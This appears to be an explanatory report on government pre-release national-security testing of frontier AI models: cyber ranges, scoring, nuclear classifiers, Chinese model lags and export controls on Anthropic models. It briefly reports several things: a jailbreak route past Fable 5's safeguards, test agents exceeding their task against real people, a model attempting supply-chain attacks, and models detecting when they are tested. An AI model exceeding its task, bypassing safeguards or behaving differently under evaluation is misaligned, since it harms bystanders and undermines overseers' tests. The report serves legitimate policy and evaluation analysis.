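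Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on the same day to ask how it would classify models, who would decide and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It remained secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

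### What the NSA means by access

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. His remark is one of the clearest public statements of the agency's aims, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean several things.

The NSA could use a model through a service the company controls, much as other customers do. This is easy to set up, but the agency can lose access, as parts of it temporarily did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the export dispute. It could instead run a copy inside a government computing environment, which is better suited to secret data, or get a model specifically to test the security of classified networks. None of these arrangements requires the agency to have the model before the public does. Federal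 customers of one OpenAI service, for example, got the GPT-5.6 models in August, after their public release in July.

Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. Defense One also found nothing in his remarks to confirm that the voluntary pre-release programme was fully running. His comment shows what the agency wants and that it is talking to developers, but it does not prove that the agency has seen every new model.

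In the June memorandum, the White House ordered agencies to buy advanced models faster to close the "capability gap" between what the public could use and what national security staff had. This suggests that many officials had less capable models than the public, although a small team at the NSA could still have had something much better than the public did.

### The exclusion of open-weight models

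The testing programme also covers fewer models than Kosiba's phrase "all the models" suggests. In early August the White House told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. A model's weights are the values set during its training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run it privately and change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models without publishing the weights.

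There are reasonable arguments for the exclusion. Officials can download a published model and test it without asking anyone. CAISI did this with models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights and is unlikely to join an NSA programme. The partner stage also makes little sense for a model that everybody will soon be able to copy. The government may also have few legal means of stopping publication. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

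The main argument against the exclusion is that testing after publication is too late to prevent misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter or suspend the service, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. So officials arguably have more reason to see an open-weight model early than a closed one. Campus Technology adds that the exclusion will become harder to defend if open models approach the hacking abilities of the best closed ones.

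The case for early testing seems stronger than the case against it, at least for American developers willing to cooperate. The legal obstacles are a reason not to make the tests compulsory, but the programme is voluntary.

### Access in Britain and Germany

UK AISI has no legal right to see a model before release either. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law on testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Voluntary access had worked well for Britain until then. The institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, and it often runs tests with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

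On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Comparable American organisations did get the model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get new models from either company.

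Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision on Mythos 5.1. One possible reason is that the American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, though Conner lists whether it does among the open questions. The order itself contains no such ban, but it gives the US government access first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the arrangement as an exclusive American preview. A developer following that sequence might make British testers wait until the American period ended.

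There is some evidence against a general ban. Around the time of the Mythos 5.1 launch, the Cabinet Office told IT Pro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release. The White House had finished its framework by then, but the framework may not yet have taken effect or may not have covered GPT-6 Astra, or the companies may have made different choices.

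Germany started later and has less access. Its government did not initially get Mythos, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. On 8 June 2026 its National Security Council approved an institute modelled partly on the British one, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. For now the institute has a small core in Berlin that draws on two existing agencies, one for cybersecurity and one that regulates telecommunications and other networks.

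This arrangement could discourage developers from volunteering information for safety tests. The network regulator also helps enforce the EU's AI Act, so companies might worry that the information would end up in an enforcement case. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) therefore recommends clearly separating the institute from the regulators. The government has said that the institute will have no regulatory role, but has not decided the institute's permanent legal form.

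Money and staff are further obstacles. UK AISI has £66 million a year and can pay more than the rest of the civil service, while German public-sector pay may be too low to attract frontier AI experts. Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up the institute as a state-owned company with more freedom over salaries. They write that Germany will depend heavily on what partner institutes abroad are willing to share until it can test models properly itself.

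## How a national security test works and what published tests found

Once a government has access to a model, its testers have to turn a broad fear, such as AI helping criminals break into company networks, into tasks the model can pass or fail. UK AISI and CAISI have published enough about their hacking tests for outsiders to follow the process in detail. Tests for nuclear risks are mostly secret, although Anthropic has published the accuracy of a tool developed from one.

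### From a fear to a score

Testers start by choosing a narrow harm, because a question like "Can this model hack?" is too vague to test. UK AISI built a simulated network, The Last Ones, to test whether a model working alone could take over a small company's network once it had got inside.

The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next, take programs apart to see how they work, and finally copy sensitive data out of a protected database. The steps fall into nine milestones, so a model that gets stuck halfway still earns a partial score. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

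Testers call a simulated network like this a cyber range. They test single skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a weakness in one system and retrieve a piece of hidden text, the "flag". These exercises are easier to repeat in large numbers, but a model that passes all of them may still be unable to plan an attack on a whole network.

The next step is elicitation. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes and shows it the results. On The Last Ones, the model works from a computer with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools. The software condenses the record of the model's work when it gets too long. Developers usually switch off the model's safeguards before testing, as in CAISI's tests.

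Testers also set a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, and it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was still getting further as it approached the limit. A score therefore reflects the tools and budget as well as the model. If one model fails with 10 million tokens and another succeeds with 100 million, the second isn't necessarily better.

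A score also needs a baseline, and UK AISI uses earlier models and human experts. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one of the institute's reverse-engineering tasks, which might take an expert about 12 hours. The institute uses many such tasks to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The human times are fairly rough because the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

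Finally, someone has to decide what score is dangerous. The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is secret, but OpenAI publishes its own. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. No test measures either ability directly, so someone has to judge whether a simulated network counts as well protected and whether an attack counts as new, and careful people could disagree.

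### Biology and nuclear weapons

A hacking test can have the model carry out a real attack on a simulated network. Biology has no equally safe test, because a comparable demonstration would require the model to help grow a dangerous pathogen.

The cheaper method is to ask the model a set of expert questions. A specialist might describe a laboratory procedure that failed and ask what went wrong. Other specialists answer the same questions so that testers can compare the model with people who do the work. Testers prefer questions whose answers are hard to find online, because otherwise they may only be measuring the model's recall of online text.

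A beginner may not be able to follow a model's answers at a laboratory bench, even if they are good on paper. To test this, researchers can run a trial with harmless organisms. They might recruit 100 people with no laboratory training and randomly give half of them a model and the other half only a search engine. If 30 of the 50 people with the model finished the procedure and 20 of the 50 without it did, the model would have raised the success rate from 40 to 60 percent. Testers call this difference "uplift". Uplift reflects what agencies fear much more closely than a quiz score does, but a trial takes so long that developers may have released a better model before it ends.

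General science scores are a poor substitute for either method. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and FrontierScience, a set of research-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology. DeepSeek's model scored within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on both. This suggests that the models have similar scientific knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether either could guide a novice through making a weapon.

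Testing an AI model for nuclear risks depends on secrets that a company can't see, so in April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's release on 21 August 2025.

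According to Anthropic, the NNSA dealt with the secrecy problem by drawing up a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To check it without giving the government its users' conversations, Anthropic generated artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which confirmed whether the labels were right. The two sides repeated this cycle several times. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts.

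The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that almost three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying, a much larger share than in real conversations. A set of 300 prompts with that mix would include only about 80 harmless ones, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts would have a 45 percent chance of flagging none of those 80.

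If one in 10,000 conversations about nuclear matters were worrying, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would produce about 99 percent false alarms. For every 10,000 conversations, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and have about a 95 percent chance of catching the worrying one.

Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The classifier seems useful as a first filter, as long as something else checks its alarms. But it measures what users ask, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include what the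 NNSA's staff got from Claude during their year of testing.

### The simulated attacks

In March 2026 Britain's NCSC looked back over 18 months of tests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in that time the best public models went from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of one.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, succeeded on 73 percent of UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

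The institute also has a range named Cooling Tower, which simulates the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to finish it, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery. A later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

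Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined results from several hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Epoch AI thinks some people underrated Mythos Preview because they looked at results from a weaker early version. This is a problem for governments, because an assessment of a model in March may not describe the version that customers get in April under the same name.

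Both ranges were in some ways easy targets. They had no defenders, a model could set off alarms without consequence, and the designers had deliberately left a route open. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

So the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder test that simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed its design. The network has three separately managed groups of Windows computers, for corporate work, administration and research. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, individual machines have automatic protection, and nobody deliberately planted a way in.

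The model starts on a machine with hacking tools and a network connection, but no password for the company's systems. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the model is told only to recover a scrambled form of the research network administrator's password.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The most quoted figures, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Some reports contrasted the five hours with the institute's five months, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute spent those months building the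 test.

The institute was most surprised by how the two Astra models got in. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical".

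A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the test network, so they could reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This flaw weakens the evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. It matters much less for comparing the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the range that both Astra models solved. The institute now plans to run separate tests, one starting outside the network and one starting with a foothold inside.

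Zero Energy was also easier than many real networks in other ways. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the security updates issued since September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. An attacker therefore had less to search through but also fewer mistakes to exploit, so it's hard to say whether these features made the test easier or harder.

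The lack of defenders is probably the biggest difference between these tests and a real attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers facing no defender succeeded between 41 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the network. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network of about 15 computers, it contained the attack completely within 48 minutes. On a company network, it tripled the time the attackers needed and cut the number of computers they took over by 45 percent. These attackers were weaker than the Astra models, and nobody has published a comparable result for Astra against an alert defender.

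### What three successes in ten attempts mean

Mythos Preview first scored 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones. That result is more serious than it sounds because an attacker can retry cheaply. UK AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85.

If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, it has a 70 percent chance of failure, so the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. This is about 83 percent after five attempts and 97 percent after ten, so a model that usually fails may still be a reliable tool for a criminal who can keep trying.

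The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that a failure has no effect on the chance of success next time. This is reasonable on a simulated network that testers reset after every run, where luck in the model's early choices may decide the outcome. It is much less reasonable for real targets. If a model can always break into three companies out of ten and can never get past the defences of the other seven, its average success rate is 30 percent, but five attempts on the same company are no more likely to succeed than one. A failed attempt may also make the next one harder by alerting the defenders, or easier if the attacker learns from it.

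The 30 percent is uncertain. A standard calculation for three successes in ten gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 65 percent, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Five attempts would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one success if the true rate were 7 percent, and a more than 99 percent chance if it were 65 percent. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish between these very different levels of danger.

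The same problem affects comparisons. The later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in roughly three out of ten comparisons. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent.

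Results often vary widely between runs in this kind of test. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced an open set of simulated networks, also found large differences in the models it tested. More attempts would help, but the median run takes 42.6 hours, so a hundred attempts would take a lot of computing. Testers therefore also report the average number of steps, which uses information from failed runs.

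### How far behind are the Chinese models?

CAISI tested a series of Chinese models as they came out. In late 2025 it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI has since stopped publishing its evaluations.

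CAISI calculated the lag with item response theory, a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

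On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 had a 10 percent chance on some task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 60 percent chance. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's lag by finding the American model it most resembled, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

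DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only about two months. The estimates differ largely because of the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's scores show.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
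| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises chosen by CAISI) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (CAISI's private software test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

On the three well-known tests at the top, DeepSeek V4 is close to the American models and beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics. On the two that CAISI put together, it is far behind. One explanation is that developers tune their models to famous tests, or that the answers have leaked into the training data. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it chose them because a Chinese rival did badly on them. It also checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. CAISI's estimate is more believable than DeepSeek's, though other tests could easily move it by a few months.

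UK AISI estimated a smaller lag when it looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open-weight model in the study, the Chinese GLM-5.2 of June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the long attacks, but AISI estimated that a full run cost only $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2.

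In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, one week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. ExploitBench, the other test, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent but never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The leading American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

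The gap may have stayed about the same since then as both sides advanced. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model, released in October and published as open weights in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

All these lags are measured between public releases. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the true American lead is three months longer than the published one. The estimates also cannot rule out a secret Chinese state model, because the institutes test only models they can download or rent.

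### Benchmarks wear out quickly

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. It can still identify weak models, but it no longer shows how good the strong ones are. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

In July, the best American models reached ExploitBench's most serious outcome on only about half of the flaws. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by September.

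UK AISI's own short tasks are also now almost too easy to measure what leading models can do. The six longest would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

This makes estimates of the pace of progress uncertain. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, the pace that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives for some areas. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The institute does not know whether these two models are part of a new, faster trend. The February estimate does not depend much on any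 one of the earlier models, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on software tasks from METR, an independent evaluator, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Some harder tests still leave models room to improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers and governments, describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". UK AISI hoped Zero Energy would leave similar room to improve, but models solved it the first time the institute used it.

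### Short tests and secret tests

Testers often have little time. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's safety report on 17 November. Four days is long enough to run an existing test but not to develop better tools and test again. The institutes ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it.

Users have months to find out what a model can do, and some of them are very good at it. David Slater of Armadin, a company that tests its customers' defences with AI, told Axios that the company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. A government test can therefore miss an ability that customers later find. UK AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

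The institute replies that people should read its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It adds that the fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what the newest models can do but lets it compare them fairly with older ones. Both answers are sensible, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most it can do, and these tests can't show that. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to assume that they would behave the same way in ordinary use.

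Secret benchmarks have a different weakness. If the NSA found that a model fell below its classified threshold, no outsider could check whether the tasks were hard enough, whether the scaffold worked or how many attempts the agency made. A faulty router in a classified test might never be discovered. The Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which built AgentCyberRange, argues for open tests that others can reproduce. But a published test can end up in the next model's training data, which may explain some of DeepSeek's good results on well-known benchmarks.

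When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, it kept the PortBench tasks private but published the scores, the token budgets and the statistical model. UK AISI publicly described its router mistake, which let readers decide how much to discount the result. The NSA could publish this kind of information about its own tests without revealing any tasks.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. During a hacking test that UK AISI reported in August 2026, AI agents with internet access went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs, although a real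 attacker would have it.

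## From test to restriction, and who can check the decision

No federal statute requires a developer to get a licence before releasing an AI model, and Executive Order 14409 states that it does not create such a requirement. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI held back its new models at officials' request. Neither restriction followed a published test result.

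### How a voluntary system can stop a release

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends a product abroad or shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, which the law also treats as an export. A chip maker that loses one foreign buyer can still sell to others, but a model offered over the internet has foreign users everywhere, including in the developer's own offices, so a broad export control can shut it down for Americans too.

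The government is also a big customer. It can cancel a developer's contracts and press other companies to drop the developer if they want government work.

Officials can also ask a company to wait. If the NSA still has doubts about a model when its 30 days run out, the developer can lawfully go ahead. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that developers know they could face legal and financial trouble if they proceed without the government's approval. By June 2026, companies had recently seen what happened to one that refused, which gave such requests more weight.

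### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract letting the Pentagon use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop those as well. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude on his terms. The court later noted that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

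Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were mixed. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, Defense One reported, but in April an appeals court refused to suspend the label. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI in wartime.

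Judge Rita Lin struck down the blacklisting on 27 August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and officials had taken two of the three measures before he wrote it. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military had installed it. Government lawyers backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust a company that had been hostile to it in the press.

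Michael is also building the Super Intelligence Force's system for collecting reports of breaches at AI companies, so a developer deciding how much to tell him has this history to consider.

The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and nobody was trying to block a release. But it showed other developers what could happen if they refused the government. Lin's ruling only partly reduces that risk, because she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from whomever it likes, so a developer that annoys the government can still lose contracts. Fortune (2026) expected the government to challenge the ruling.

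### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards to stop it from helping hackers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower tricks, so it monitored use of the model and kept customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate.

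The government had therefore helped test Fable's safeguards, and the launch went ahead. The restriction came from a private tip. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models, took its safety concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Researchers had reportedly found a way past some of the safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under its terms, the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

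Accounts differ on how serious the bypass was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises public reports that it gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, a demonstration found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

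Both accounts could be partly true. A defender and an attacker may both begin by asking a model to find flaws in code, and a demonstration on easy flaws doesn't show what the same trick would produce on a difficult target. Still, if anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable did little to protect people. Commerce could have published evidence against this argument, but it made its case in private.

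Another account suggests the letter may have been less of a surprise to Anthropic. Officials first asked the company to fix the problem and temporarily disable the model, and it reportedly refused, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, which draws on a report in The Economist. The claim comes from unofficial sources, and Anthropic's statement didn't mention such a request. If it is true, the letter enforced an informal request that Anthropic had refused.

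Lutnick's letter was what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, so called because the Commerce Department privately informs a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce fairly regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about particular customers, often in China. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered all foreigners. Commerce doesn't publish these letters, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent this one.

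The shutdown coincided with a G7 summit where many were already discussing "tech sovereignty", the idea that countries should avoid relying on American companies. Lutnick was there to discuss giving other countries more access to advanced models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the government's willingness to cut off foreign users so abruptly had made its programme for exporting American AI irrelevant. A senior official defended Lutnick, telling Axios that he was "fixing a problem".

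On 26 June, two weeks after the controls were imposed, Lutnick eased them with a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the less restricted model came back first, which makes sense if the aim was to help defenders before anyone else. The arrangement resembled the trusted-partner stage in the executive order, but Commerce imposed it through a licence requirement before the voluntary framework existed.

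The controls on both models lasted 18 days. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted them and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, preserved the notice, in which Anthropic gave no reason for the change.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. After it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and gave the government the partners' names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it, according to the Center for American Progress. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models to the public that month.

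The delay was short, and OpenAI called it a "short-term step" while it helped the administration develop the new framework. The company may have thought cooperation was the quickest way to a full release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited launch to pressure from the administration and describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. Altman's tone suggests OpenAI would not have chosen a limited launch. Its executives also knew that Anthropic's best public model had been offline for two weeks.

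Commerce apparently did not send OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. OpenAI mentioned only a request. A request needs no legal basis, sets no deadline, and gives the company nothing to appeal. If OpenAI had not disclosed the request, customers might have assumed that the models weren't ready.

### Reports of other blocked models

Some requests may never have been announced. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

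VandeHei, writing in Axios, names no source for these claims, doesn't identify the models or their developers, and gives no dates. "Several" might refer only to known cases, since officials pulled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and limited the GPT-5.6 models. "Rejected" suggests something more, such as a model that officials examined and the developer then never released. The executive order gives the NSA no power to reject a model, so a rejection would have to be another request or another letter from Commerce.

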